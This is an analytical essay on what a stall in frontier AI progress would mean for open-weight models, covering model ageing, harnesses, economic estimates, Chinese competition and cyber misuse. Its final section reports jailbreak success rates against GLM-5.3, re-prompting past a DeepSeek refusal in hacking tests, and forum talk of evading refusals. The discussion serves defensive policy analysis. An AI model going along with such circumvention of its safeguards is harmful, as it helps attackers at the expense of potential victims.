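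If the frontier had stopped advancing, the gap would not grow while Moonshot was training, so the rule would delay its catching up but not leave it permanently further behind. The estimate is also for a complete loss of access, though the government can grant licences.

The US government has also targeted distillation. On 8 September three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models (The Next Web, 2026, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*). The accusation extended a campaign that Kratsios began with a memo in April (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models*).

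American companies may limit distillation before the government does. In October Anthropic stopped users from editing earlier parts of a conversation to draw out the model's reasoning, and it began charging for some malicious requests even when they returned nothing useful. Zhou reports that, according to Anthropic, these measures cut how much reasoning outsiders could extract by 90–99%. Anthropic has asked other American companies to adopt similar defences, because distillers could otherwise move to a less protected service.

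This would affect Chinese developers less than losing chips would, because they have other methods of training their models, and those methods all need computing power.

### If new releases ended

At least nine companies have recently published strong open-weight language models: Amazon, Meta, Nvidia, Reflection AI, Mistral, Moonshot, Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba. If each had an even chance of stopping and they decided independently, the chance that all nine would stop would be 1 in 512. But a financial crash would hit all of them at once, and if it gave each a 90% chance of stopping, the chance that all would stop would be 39%. The companies' variety of motives therefore protects well against one of them changing its policy, but much less against a general loss of funding.

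Even if all nine stopped, people would keep the models they already had. A stricter licence on the next Qwen model would not change the terms of earlier ones, and a US rule that prevented Moonshot from training a successor would not stop anyone from running Kimi K3. Users would lose the supply of replacements, including the smaller models that have done most to reduce running costs. A company that uses an open model to sort invoices might not notice for years, but one counting on next year's model to write its software would have to pay for a closed model or keep using an older open one.

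## How does a released model age, and can it still improve?

A downloaded model's weights stay the same while facts and software change. Users can make up for much of this by giving the model current information. They can also get better results from an old model by training it further, letting it compute for longer, or improving the software around it.

### Facts after the cutoff

A model's knowledge cutoff, the date when its training data ends, is less sharp than it sounds. *LLMLagBench* (2025) found several partial cutoffs within single models, and developers' stated dates could be wrong by months or even years. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) found that models' accuracy on medical guidelines fell roughly linearly as the guidelines became more recent, with no sudden drop at the cutoff. This is probably because people keep writing about a fact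 for years, so even facts from shortly before the cutoff are rare in the training data.

Search restores most of the missing knowledge, but only in models that use it well. In *LiveNewsBench*, Zhang, McKeown and Muresan (2026) asked models 200 questions about news from November and December 2025. Models could make up to five searches and open up to five pages per question.

| Model | Correct without search | Correct with search |
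|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 Thinking | 10% | 84.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (closed) | 13% | 82% |
| Qwen3 8B | 3.5% | 49.5% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 14% | 48% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 10% | 27% |

Kimi K2 Thinking wrote its search commands in the wrong format in 44% of cases, compared with 0.5% for DeepSeek's model. Kimi's low score is therefore due more to poor tool handling than to being out of date.

Correcting a model's outdated information can be harder than supplying information it lacks. *Retrieved but Not Read* (Walters, Chen and Toni, 2026) uses 225 facts that had changed since mid-February 2026, such as who runs a company or which club a footballer plays for. Search made models 27 to 42 percentage points better at judging whether a statement was still true. On open questions, six open-weight set-ups with search gave the current answer 86% to 95% of the time, excluding questions they declined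 to answer.

Many of the remaining mistakes came from models that read only the short extracts on the results page. Google's gemma-4-31b accepted an outdated claim about 14 of 50 athletes when it had to find the right page itself, but made no such mistakes when the page was already in its prompt. The smaller qwen3-8b still accepted 8 of 49 outdated claims with the page in its prompt. Walters and colleagues examined qwen3-8b's internal calculations on similar questions. When it failed, the new club was the more likely answer at first, but the old club became more likely in the last few layers of the network.

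None of these tests covers a model that is many years out of date. Such a model would need to search for a larger share of its answers, which would make it slower and more expensive to use.

Skills seem to age less than facts. A model that can follow a proof today should still be able to follow one in ten years. *Test of Time* (2025) tested eight frontier models on questions that another model wrote from scientific papers, and found that performance did not decline on papers published after the models' training cutoffs. On older tests that had shown a decline, rewording the questions could remove it.

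### Software that has moved on

Programming requires both skill and factual knowledge. The logic of a program may not age, but the program depends on libraries of other people's code, whose developers rename or remove commands with each new version. *Closing the knowledge gap with agent skills* (Schmid and McDonald, 2026) reports how Google's models handled 117 requests for code that uses Google's own Gemini service. Two Gemini 3 models used the current toolkit only 6.8% of the time, and the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro used it 28% of the time. With a short guide and access to the documentation, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached at least 95% in every category.

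How a model gets documentation can matter as much as whether the documentation exists. In Vercel's *AGENTS.md outperforms skills in our agent evals*, a coding agent passed 53% of tests on new features of Next.js, a toolkit for building websites. Optional documentation made no difference, because the agent ignored it in 56% of cases. Telling the agent to read the documentation raised the pass rate to 79%, and putting an index of the documentation in its permanent instructions raised the rate to 100%. Next.js now includes the documentation in the package that developers install, so even a model without internet access can read the right version.

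These were small tests by companies writing about their own products, and academic studies have found weaker results. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (Ashik, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 older models on 270 changes to Python libraries. When the models had only a short note about the change, 43% of the programs that tried to follow it ran successfully. Full documentation raised this to 66%, and techniques such as asking the model to check its own work added about 11 points.

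*Beyond Repository Boundaries* (Le-Anh, Le Hai and colleagues, 2026) tested 316 programming tasks with both older and newer versions of the same libraries. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 solved 41% with the newer versions and 32% with the older ones, so a model can be too new for the libraries it works with, as well as too old. Documentation helped only with the older versions. Retrieving the relevant parts of the library's code worked better, raising the scores to 46% with the newer versions and 38% with the older ones.

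A company could avoid the problem by freezing its libraries at versions in the model's training data, but it would then miss security fixes. A model trained before a flaw became public may also keep recommending the affected version. According to earlier research cited in *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (2026), the age of the training data is the main reason models suggest outdated commands.

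Flaws in a downloaded model are harder to repair than flaws in an online service, because someone has to publish a correction and every user has to install it. Without a correction, a trick that gets past the model's refusals will keep working. *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (2026) describes two kinds of repair for outdated programming knowledge. One replaces old commands as the model writes them, leaving the weights unchanged, and the other edits the weights to favour the new commands. Both need someone to track which commands have changed.

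### Training the same base again

The most direct way to improve an old model is to give it more post-training. *Thomson* (2026) describes a model made by further training Qwen3.5-397B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. The new model averaged 71.9 across four groups of tests, compared with about 65.1 for the original.

*KARL* (2026) reports a larger effect on a narrower task. Its developers used reinforcement learning to train GLM 4.5 Air, a model from Zhipu, to find and use information. After three rounds of training, the model did as well in one attempt as the original did in the best of eight, and the best of two attempts beat the original's best of sixteen.

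This kind of training needs weights that the user can change, but not a new base model. It could be worth more in a plateau than it is now, because a specialised model would not soon face competition from a better general one.

### More attempts

Users can also pay for more computation per answer. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, then

chance of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k

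If each attempt has a 20% chance of success, eight independent attempts give an 83% chance of at least one success. Repeated attempts are most useful when a check, such as a test that a program must pass, can identify the correct answer. Without one, the user has to choose or combine the answers. Combining four answers from the original Qwen3.5-397B raised its average score by 6.1 points, almost as much as the extra training in *Thomson* did. But combining answers this way costs about four times as much per question, whereas the training is a one-time expense. The gains also overlap, since combining four answers from the retrained model added only 2.0 points.

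Faster inference code lets a model make more attempts in the same time. The 36% speed-up from speculative decoding on a home graphics card allows 11 attempts in the time eight used to take. In the example above, that raises the chance of success from 83% to 91% with the same weights and hardware.

### Better software around the model

An AI agent consists of a model and a harness, the software that gives the model instructions, supplies its tools and controls what happens after each step. Some of the largest measured gains for models with unchanged weights come from adapting the harness to a particular job. In *Better Harnesses, Smaller Models*, Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to redesign the harness for each of seven routine business tasks.

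| Model | Average score, general harness | Average score, adapted harness | Cost per task, adapted harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-4-26b | 31.4% | 80.2% | $0.07 |
| qwen3-coder-30b | 26.9% | 74.8% | $0.06 |
| ministral-3-8b | 9.5% | 25.0% | $0.10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (closed) | 89.7% | not tested | $1.74 (general harness) |

In one task, the agent had to review equipment requests and keep each department within its budget. The new harness gave gemma-4-26b a fixed plan and fewer tools, and stopped it from sending the same message twice. Its score rose from 75% to 98.3%, slightly above Gemini's 97.3%.

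The averages make the improvement look more general than it is. In several tasks the small models scored 5% or less with the general harness, so a few corrections could produce large gains. The method also worked less well on varied work. In two tasks where Yang and colleagues controlled the variety of cases, the average score with an adapted harness fell from 89% to 68% as variety increased. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) warns that some other studies search for a better harness on the same benchmark they use to report the result. Yang and colleagues instead kept 60% of their cases for the final test.

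Better harnesses can also narrow the gap between open and closed models. *Harness-Zero* (2026) tested two models on spreadsheets, everyday apps and chemistry. An improved harness raised the average score of the open-weight DeepSeek-V4-Pro from 60.7 to 78.4 and that of OpenAI's closed GPT-5.6 Sol from 76.5 to 83.8, narrowing the gap from about 16 points to about 5. In *StarHarness* (2026), a harness developed with one of OpenAI's models was used unchanged with Qwen3.5-27B and raised its score on ITBench, a test of IT support work, from 25.6% to 70.0%.

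The two harness designers named so far, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, were closed models, but a model can do some of this work for itself. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) found that GPT-5.4-mini raised its score by 0.17 to 0.22 with a harness it designed itself. Stronger designers achieved larger gains, up to 0.31 on one platform. If frontier progress stalled, many strong models would still be available to design harnesses for weaker ones. A harness would also stay useful for longer if its owner had no reason to switch models.

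### Ivanov's fixed-perplexity analysis

These experiments measure one improvement at a time. In November 2026 Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much open-weight models have improved for reasons other than better base models. The analysis was a response to OpenAI's proposal to slow AI development by limiting perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text:

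perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log p)

Here p is the probability the model gave each token that actually came next, and N is the number of tokens. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one eighth has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options at each step. Lower perplexity is better. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss used in scaling laws, so the fall in loss from 1.94 to 1.78 under the Chinchilla formula would lower perplexity from about 7.0 to 5.9.

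Taylor and McCoy explain in *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark* that raw perplexities are hard to compare across models because models divide text into tokens differently. A model that cuts text into shorter pieces has more predictions to make, but each one is usually easier. Ivanov corrected for these differences and measured perplexity on websites, code and miscellaneous text, all published after the tested models' training cutoffs.

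The sample consisted of 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to 1 trillion weights. It included every such model for which Ivanov had an ECI score and access to the base model, except DeepSeek V4 Pro, which was too large for the computer. Ivanov then fitted the equation

ECI = a + b × log(perplexity of the base model) + c × release date

The coefficient c measures how much higher a later model scores when its base model is no better at predicting text. It was 6.9 ECI points a year (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so c was 52% of that rate (95% interval 35% to 75%).

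The equation explains 90% of the variation in ECI scores. Changing the type of text used to measure perplexity made little difference to the estimate. Larger changes to the method, such as using models from only one laboratory, moved it more, but the margin of error always included 52%.

At 6.9 points a year, a model released in July 2026 would score about 10 points higher than one released 18 months earlier with an equally good base. That is more than the eight-point capability gap between the best open and closed models. But these are two different models, and the older one's score did not rise by itself. Nobody in this analysis retrained an old base with newer methods, so how much of the difference it could recover was not measured.

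The release date is also a proxy for everything else that changed over those 18 months, including the amount of post-training, the quality of the training tasks and the length of the models' reasoning. Base models may have improved in ways that perplexity doesn't measure. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows that a more accurate model can have a worse perplexity than a less accurate one if its confidence has grown more than its accuracy justifies.

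Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to closed models. Post-training may improve them more or less than it improves open models. If closed-model developers could no longer improve their base models, they would put much more effort into post-training, which might speed up the gains or exhaust them sooner. Some of the open models' gains probably also came from distillation, which leading closed models cannot rely on in the same way.

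### Where the gains might run out

People may be able to do more with base models even if the models themselves plateau, but the base model still affects how much other methods can add. Shen, Li and colleagues studied this in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), using small models trained on human chess games and then on chess puzzles. The better a model had learned to predict moves in pre-training, the better it solved puzzles after a given amount of reinforcement learning. Models with more pre-training also improved faster. A smaller check with mathematics showed the same pattern.

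Within the range they tested, each tenfold increase in computing power for reinforcement learning added about the same number of points:

score = starting score + B × log₁₀(compute / starting compute)

Here B is the gain from each tenfold increase. Shen and colleagues expect the curve to level off eventually, but their runs were too short to show where. Gains can become unaffordable long before that, because each further gain of B requires another tenfold increase. As an extreme case, suppose that all of Ivanov's 6.9 points a year came from using ten times as much computing power for reinforcement learning each year. If developers could only double that computing power each year, the gain would fall to 2.1 points a year.

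Researchers disagree on whether reinforcement learning teaches a model anything new. *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States* (2026) argues that current methods mostly make a model more likely to give answers it could already produce. The results in *KARL* suggest otherwise, since the trained model solved in two attempts problems that the original could not solve in sixteen. The chess experiments partly support both views. On easy puzzles, training mainly reinforced moves the model already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes brought out correct moves the model had almost never produced, but it also reinforced wrong ones.

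Different developers may also run into the same limits. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (Duan, 2026) compared 18 training runs on two small base models, using up to 1,532 competition mathematics problems. Among the problems a base model rarely solved, separate runs on that base largely improved on the same ones, but the overlap between the two bases was weak. If larger models behave the same way, many teams training one old base would solve much the same problems and fail on the same ones.

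Better harnesses have a similar weakness. *Elicitation or Expansion?* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2026) compared small models in improved harnesses with larger models in basic ones. On LawBench, where models work out the charges in a legal case, gpt-oss-20b beat gpt-oss-120b by 16 points when each had one attempt. With 64 attempts each, the larger model solved 60% of the cases and the smaller one 56%. The improved harness mostly made the small model more reliable on cases it could already solve.

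A harness can make new tasks possible when the model lacks only information. One question in the study asked who produced the film *Blow Out*. The original harness never found the right page in 128 attempts, while the improved one searched for the film itself and led to the correct answer 122 times. But on the hardest questions of this type, Qwen3-8B solved 71% within 128 attempts using the original harness and 71% to 73% using improved ones. The larger Qwen3-32B solved 78% with the original harness.

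An old model would therefore probably keep improving longest at routine work, where it already succeeds some of the time and its owner can describe the procedure and check the result. A company could keep making its invoice-sorting agent more reliable for years, but it might make little progress on an engineering problem that the base model almost never solves.

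## What would the economy gain from models that had stopped improving?

Businesses can take decades to get the full benefit of a new technology. They have to buy equipment to go with it, reorganise their work and learn what it does well, and this can continue after the technology has matured. AI models that had stopped improving could therefore keep raising output for years, but estimates of how much they would add differ more than tenfold.

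### How factories adopted electricity

The economist Paul David described the best-known example in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Thomas Edison opened his first power stations in the early 1880s, but in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. Their share didn't pass half until around 1920, and the big gains in productivity came in the decade that followed.

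In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts connected the shafts to the machines. Many owners first used an electric motor to turn the same shafts, which saved some energy but left the rest of the factory as it was. The larger gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor. Buildings no longer had to support heavy shafts, so owners could build lighter, single-storey factories and arrange the machines in the order the work required. Workers could also stop one machine for repairs without stopping the others.

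The change was slow because the old factories still worked and replacing them early was rarely profitable. Architects and engineers also needed experience designing the new kind. Much of the delay had little to do with the quality of the motors, although the technology was not entirely static, since electricity became cheaper during those years.

Companies using AI may be at a similar stage. 赵's *Anthropic首席经济学家前瞻“AI未来”* (2026) reports a talk in which Peter McCrory, Anthropic's chief economist, tried to explain why AI had not yet clearly raised American productivity. He described a "J-curve", in which companies first pay for experiments and reorganisation and benefit later. For example, a large company's data may sit in separate systems that a model cannot use until someone connects and explains them.

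People also get better at using the same tools. Anthropic (2026) found that more experienced users bring Claude higher-value tasks and succeed more often. Some of that difference is probably selection, since people who get poor results are more likely to give up.

A plateau could encourage companies to reorganise. Suppose a company spends $10 million redesigning a department around a particular model and saves $4 million a year. It loses $2 million if a new model makes the design obsolete after two years, but gains $10 million if the design lasts for five.

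### Acemoglu's estimate

Two well-known estimates hold AI's abilities fixed and ask what would happen as people used them more widely. Acemoglu's *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025) estimates the effect on total factor productivity, which is the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital:

gain = share of tasks affected × labour saving per task × labour's share of cost

Acemoglu starts with an estimate that AI could help with 19.9% of the work in the American economy, measured by its value. Using it would be profitable within ten years for only 23% of that work, which leaves 4.6%. For those tasks, AI saves 27% of the labour, and labour makes up about 53.5% of the cost:

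gain = 0.046 × 0.27 × 0.535 ≈ 0.66%

That is the total gain over ten years. Acemoglu thinks even this figure is too high, because the early experiments tested AI on tasks that are easy to learn, and harder tasks would probably benefit less.

### Anthropic's estimate

Anthropic's estimate in November 2025 was much larger, at 1.8 percentage points of extra labour productivity growth a year for ten years. Labour productivity is output per hour worked, so it also rises when companies buy more equipment.

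Anthropic had Claude read 100,000 conversations and estimate how long each task would take a professional with and without AI. On average, the tasks would take about 90 minutes without AI, and AI saved 80% of that time. Anthropic then combined the savings across the economy:

gain = Σ (task's share of total wages × log(time without AI / time with AI))

Anthropic counted zero gain from tasks that did not appear in the conversations. It assumed that everyone would be using AI for the other tasks within ten years, but that neither the models nor people's skill in using them would improve. Software developers accounted for 19% of the total gain.

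In terms of total factor productivity, Anthropic's figure is about 1.08 points a year, or 10.8% over the decade without compounding. That is 16 times Acemoglu's estimate. Working backwards from the average saving shows roughly where the difference comes from:

| | Acemoglu | Anthropic | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work affected | 4.6% | about 11% | 2.4 |
| Gain per task, as counted | 0.27 | 1.61 | 6.0 |
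| Labour's share of cost | 0.535 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| Gain over ten years | 0.66% | 10.8% | 16 |

Most of the difference comes from the gain per task. Anthropic's time saving is three times as large as Acemoglu's, and using logarithms doubles that ratio, because a task that takes a fifth of the time counts as a gain of log 5, or 1.61, instead of 0.8, the fraction of time saved.

The logarithm assumes that people would use the time they save to do more of the work that AI has sped up. Suppose that AI makes a quarter of someone's job five times as fast. Under Anthropic's formula, that person's output rises by 50%. But a home inspector who writes reports faster still has to travel to every house. If each finished product still needs the same mix of tasks, output rises by only 25%.

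The time savings are also uncertain, partly because conversations with Claude don't show how long people spend checking or correcting its work afterwards. Randomised trials, mostly of earlier models, have typically found smaller savings, including 56%, 40%, 26% and 14%, and in some cases AI slowed people down.

### Allowing for failures and bottlenecks

In January 2026 Anthropic revised its calculation using a million conversations and a million requests from software connected directly to Claude. It reduced each task's time saving to account for how often Claude failed, and tested what would happen if slow tasks held up the rest of a job.

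| Assumption | Extra growth a year | Extra output per hour after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Original method | 1.8 points | 20% |
| Allowing for failures | 1.0–1.2 points | 10–13% |
| Allowing for bottlenecks | 0.7–0.9 points | 7–9% |
| Allowing for both | 0.6–0.8 points | 6–8% |
| Workers can specialise in the tasks AI speeds up most | 2.2–2.6 points | 24–29% |

The estimate also depends on which tasks it includes. Anthropic included only those that made up at least 0.02% of its sample. It chose that threshold because it reproduced the earlier result of 1.8 points, so the agreement between the two versions is not independent evidence for 1.8. Including rarer tasks would have raised the figure to about 5 points a year.

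The cautious range of 0.6 to 0.8 points seems the most reasonable starting point for models of that period, since failures and bottlenecks are both common in real jobs. Over a decade, that range would still add five to seven times as much total factor productivity as Acemoglu estimates.

Both estimates are based on models that are now out of date. Acemoglu's 27% is the average of a 40% saving in a writing experiment with an early version of ChatGPT and a 14% gain among customer-service staff who used an even older model. The 23% comes from a study of computer vision, in which companies often had to pay for custom systems. Cheap general-purpose models should make AI profitable for more tasks. If AI saved 80% of the labour on all the tasks that Acemoglu considers exposed, the same formula would give 8.5%.

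Anthropic's January data came from the week before it released Claude Opus 4.5. Its best model at the time, Sonnet 4.5, had a time horizon of about two hours on METR's software tasks, compared with up to 27 hours for today's models on METR's newer set. More reliable models would reduce the correction for failures, which took 0.6 to 0.8 points off the original estimate, and could take on tasks missing from the sample. If progress stopped now, the economy would therefore probably have more to gain than either estimate suggests. How much more is unclear, because time horizons mostly measure software work and longer horizons wouldn't reduce the home inspector's travel.

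### Does capability set the pace?

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on changes in capability. They expect models to keep improving quickly. But if they are right about what sets the pace, a plateau would cost the economy little at first, because companies would still be adapting to the models they already had.

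The best support for the opposite view, that most of AI's value lies in abilities it has yet to reach, comes from Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a paper from Anthropic. Brown's *How AI might reshape the economy* (2026) summarises their three scenarios for the United States in 2030:

| Scenario | Share of tasks using AI | Gain in GDP | Extra annual output |
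|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 4% | 1.6% | $0.5 trillion |
| Substantial | 12% | 8.3% | $2.8 trillion |
| Extreme | nearly a third | 32% | $10.9 trillion |

Between the first and last scenarios, the share of tasks rises about eightfold and the gain twentyfold. The substantial scenario's gain is about a quarter of the extreme scenario's. But the scenarios combine stronger models with faster adoption and larger savings per task, so they don't show how much of the gain would disappear if only capability stopped improving. They also leave out recessions and financial turmoil, which could easily accompany a plateau.

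The two views differ less if they apply to different periods. Suppose today's models could raise output by 20%, and companies achieve that gain in equal steps over ten years. Without a plateau, each year's new models would add another 10%, which companies would also take ten years to achieve.

| Years from now | Gain with a plateau | Gain with continued progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4% | 5% |
| 5 | 10% | 20% |
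| 10 | 20% | 65% |

After two years the economy has lost very little to the plateau, and after ten it has lost more than two thirds of the possible gain. The numbers are invented, but the pattern holds whenever companies need years to adopt each new generation of models. The losses would grow sooner if new models were so capable that companies had to reorganise little to use them, for instance because the models could connect a company's data themselves.

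### The savings that buyers leave unclaimed

Companies could also save money by choosing cheaper models. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, estimated how much customers lose by staying with closed models when better and cheaper open ones are available. They used price and usage data from June to August 2025 from OpenRouter, a marketplace for models. For each week, they compared each closed model with open models that cost less and scored higher on a benchmark. When they found one, they calculated what customers would have saved by switching completely.

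For example, an open Qwen model answered 75% of a set of graduate-level science questions correctly, compared with 67% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and cost $0.18 per million tokens instead of $2.00. Yet customers used GPT-4.1 far more. Switching to open models would have cut total spending on OpenRouter by 57% to 80%, depending on the benchmark and on how Nagle and Yue chose the replacement. Applying the median of 70.6% to an estimated world market of $35.1 billion gives savings of $24.8 billion for 2025.

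OpenRouter handles only about 1% of that market, so the total is rough. Benchmarks can also fail to measure qualities such as safety, style and a tendency to make things up, and prices per token don't reflect how many tokens a task takes. Nagle and Yue treat the total as the value customers place on everything other than price and benchmark scores, and do not assume customers are making a mistake.

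Some of their possible explanations are good reasons to stay with a closed model. A company may have spent months adapting its prompts and software to it, or may want an established supplier to hold responsible if something goes wrong. The $24.8 billion figure doesn't include the cost of switching. Other explanations involve poor information or excessive caution. Some buyers don't know a better model has come out, and some managers feel safer choosing a famous name. Nagle also met companies that thought an open model would make their private data public, according to Eastwood's *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?* That fear is mistaken if the company runs the model itself.

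A plateau would weaken several of these obstacles. Buyers would have time to compare models, and a company that paid to switch would benefit for longer. Even without a plateau, the open-weight share of tokens on OpenRouter has risen from about 20% in Nagle and Yue's data to 69.1% in Tunguz's *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*. But the remaining savings have probably shrunk, at least as a share of spending, because OpenAI and Anthropic have released much cheaper closed models since Nagle and Yue collected their data.

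Most of the $24.8 billion would also be a transfer from AI companies to their customers, with no direct change in what the economy produces. Learning to use a model well would be worth much more to the economy than finding the cheapest one, since 0.6 points of extra productivity growth would add about $190 billion to American output in the first year alone.

### Who would gain?

If many companies could offer equally good models, more of the value would shift from the companies that make them to their customers. Nagle and Yue expect much of the value to come from applications built on models, such as programming tools and customer-service agents. Interconnects predicts that the open-model economy will capture far more value than the closed labs, but that many companies will share it.

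Application makers might not keep their gains either. If a rival can download the same model and copy the product, competition will force them to pass most of the savings on to users. Businesses would be best placed to keep their profits if they had something that others cannot download, such as medical records, a trusted brand or long experience of a particular trade.

Equal access would also remove one advantage of having the best model. McCrory said in the same talk that when AI agents negotiate, the side with the stronger model consistently gets the better deal, and that people don't notice. A small supplier negotiating with a large retailer would be less exposed to that disadvantage if both could use similar models.

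The effect on workers is harder to predict. In all three of Korinek and colleagues' scenarios, income shifts from workers to investors. In the extreme one, labour's share falls from 60% to 45%, but the economy is 32% larger than it would have been without AI, so workers collectively earn about the same in either case. A plateau would make that outcome less likely by leaving more tasks to people. Research by Gans and Goldfarb, which Anthropic cites, suggests that partial automation can raise workers' income, because the tasks AI cannot do become more valuable.

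Some jobs could still get worse. Anthropic found that the tasks people give Claude require an average of 14.4 years of education, compared with 13.2 for all tasks. A travel agent might no longer plan trips and be left with printing tickets and taking payments, while a property manager might lose the record-keeping and spend more time negotiating. If models stopped improving, these divisions of work between people and AI could last for decades.

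Poorer countries could gain a lot from free weights, but only if they could afford to run them. The software company Citrix (2026) estimates that running the most capable open-weight models at full speed takes about $300,000 of data-centre hardware. If 1,000 occasional users could share that hardware for three years, it would cost each of them $100 a year, plus electricity and staff. A university or ministry could realistically buy the hardware, but most small businesses would have to rent it.

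Running costs also matter more where wages are low. The average task in Anthropic's first study would cost $55 in American wages, so saving 80% of the time is worth $44. Where wages are a tenth as high, the same saving is worth $4.40. A company that had to spend $5 on computing for the task would use AI in the United States but not in the lower-wage country. Further falls in running costs would spread AI to places where it doesn't yet pay, even if the models stayed the same.

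A lack of skills could also hold countries back. Anthropic found that people in richer countries more often work back and forth with Claude, while use in poorer countries concentrates on coursework and a few specific applications.

### Would an American crash help China?

Chatham House's *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025) argues that China would be best placed to supply these countries if a plateau caused a financial crash. The British think tank expects American AI companies to raise prices and turn to defence contracts if they lose funding. Chinese developers have more varied funding, including from the state, and have concentrated on cheaper open models and practical uses. They could therefore take over the markets that American companies left, as Chinese firms have done with mobile phones and solar power. Countries that built Chinese AI into their infrastructure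 would then find it harder to switch suppliers.

Chatham House calls this "only one hypothetical future". It started from the claim that language models were already hitting a plateau in December 2025, which the progress of 2026 has contradicted. The argument about what would follow a plateau doesn't depend on that claim, but parts of it also look weak. Cheap data centres left by a crash could push American prices down instead of up, and Amazon and Meta could keep supporting open models with money from their other businesses.

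Chinese developers may also be less protected than Chatham House assumes, because they still depend partly on American chips and models. Artzi notes in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* that if the accusations of distillation are true, open models are largely benefiting from the closed companies' spending. Artzi adds that outsiders cannot tell how far Chinese laboratories support themselves or rely on state subsidies. If they rely mainly on subsidies, they could survive a crash more easily, but only while the government was willing to pay.

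The argument is more convincing on price. Governments with small budgets will tend to choose good free models, and Nagle too warns that American influence could decline if those models come only from China. But a downloaded model creates less dependence than a Chinese telephone network or an online service. Chatham House worries about data harvesting and kill switches, but Alibaba could use neither against a hospital that runs Qwen on its own disconnected server. A hidden flaw in the weights would still be a risk. The hospital could also rent the model from an American or Indian host, which would earn the money instead of Alibaba. During a plateau, the hospital would depend even less on Alibaba because it would seldom need a new version.

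## What would it mean for misuse and for defence?

Developers cannot monitor or cut off anyone who runs a downloaded model on their own server, whether that is a hospital or a criminal. If frontier progress stopped and open developers caught up, anyone who could pay to run a large model would have the most dangerous capability available. But that capability would also stop growing, so defenders could prepare for a roughly constant threat.

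The company behind a closed model can monitor requests, block suspicious ones, ban users and fix safeguards that people find ways around. These measures depend on controlling access to the model, so they end permanently once the weights are released, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, an analysis by the UK government's AI Security Institute. A downloaded model may still refuse harmful requests, but people who have the weights can often train it to stop refusing.

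Many attackers don't need to do that. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026), Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues found that simple techniques got past the safeguards of Zhipu's GLM-5.3 between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, and never got past Claude's. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu, but other testers have had similar experiences. When DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, AISI simply asked again. Within weeks of GLM-5.2's release, hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get around its refusals, a security consultant told Axios (*China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, 2026).

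### The lag in hacking ability

Open-weight models trail closed ones by roughly four to seven months in cyber capability. AISI gave models 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, and the open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a closed model almost seven months older. The simulated network had no staff or software defending it, so real companies may be harder to attack. In 2025, AISI measured lags of six to ten months.

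Epoch AI estimates that the newer GLM-5.3 is six to seven months behind on cyber skills (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). GLM-5.3 scores 160 on a version of the ECI for cyber skills, compared with 165 for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April, and 171 for the best closed models in October (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Some of these scores rest on only a few tests. The two lag estimates come from different tests, so they don't show that the lag has grown since GLM-5.2.

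### Adaptation buffers

The policy researcher Helen Toner calls this delay an "adaptation buffer". Her *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* starts from two opposite trends in cost. The best model costs more to train each year, but the cost of reaching any fixed level of ability falls quickly. A government can therefore keep track of the few organisations able to build the most advanced models, but not of everyone able to reproduce an older one. Toner compares this to a world where a nuclear bomb needed less uranium every year, until inspectors had to worry about the traces in ordinary soil.

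Helping a novice attack a power grid takes a fixed level of ability. Toner recommends preparing in the months between a frontier model reaching that level and open models catching up. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) uses "adaptation" for any measure that reduces the harm expected from a capability that has spread to a given extent. Such measures need not involve AI. For instance, a company that keeps offline backups will lose less to an attack, whatever model the attacker used.

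A plateau would turn a short buffer into a long one. Suppose that open models match the frontier after six months and that defenders need 18 months to prepare for each new capability. As long as the frontier keeps advancing, defences stay 12 months of progress behind the models that attackers can download. The table shows what happens if it stops, with all distances in months of frontier progress:

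| Months after the frontier stops | Open models behind the frontier | Defences behind the frontier | Defences behind open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 18 | 12 |
| 6 | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

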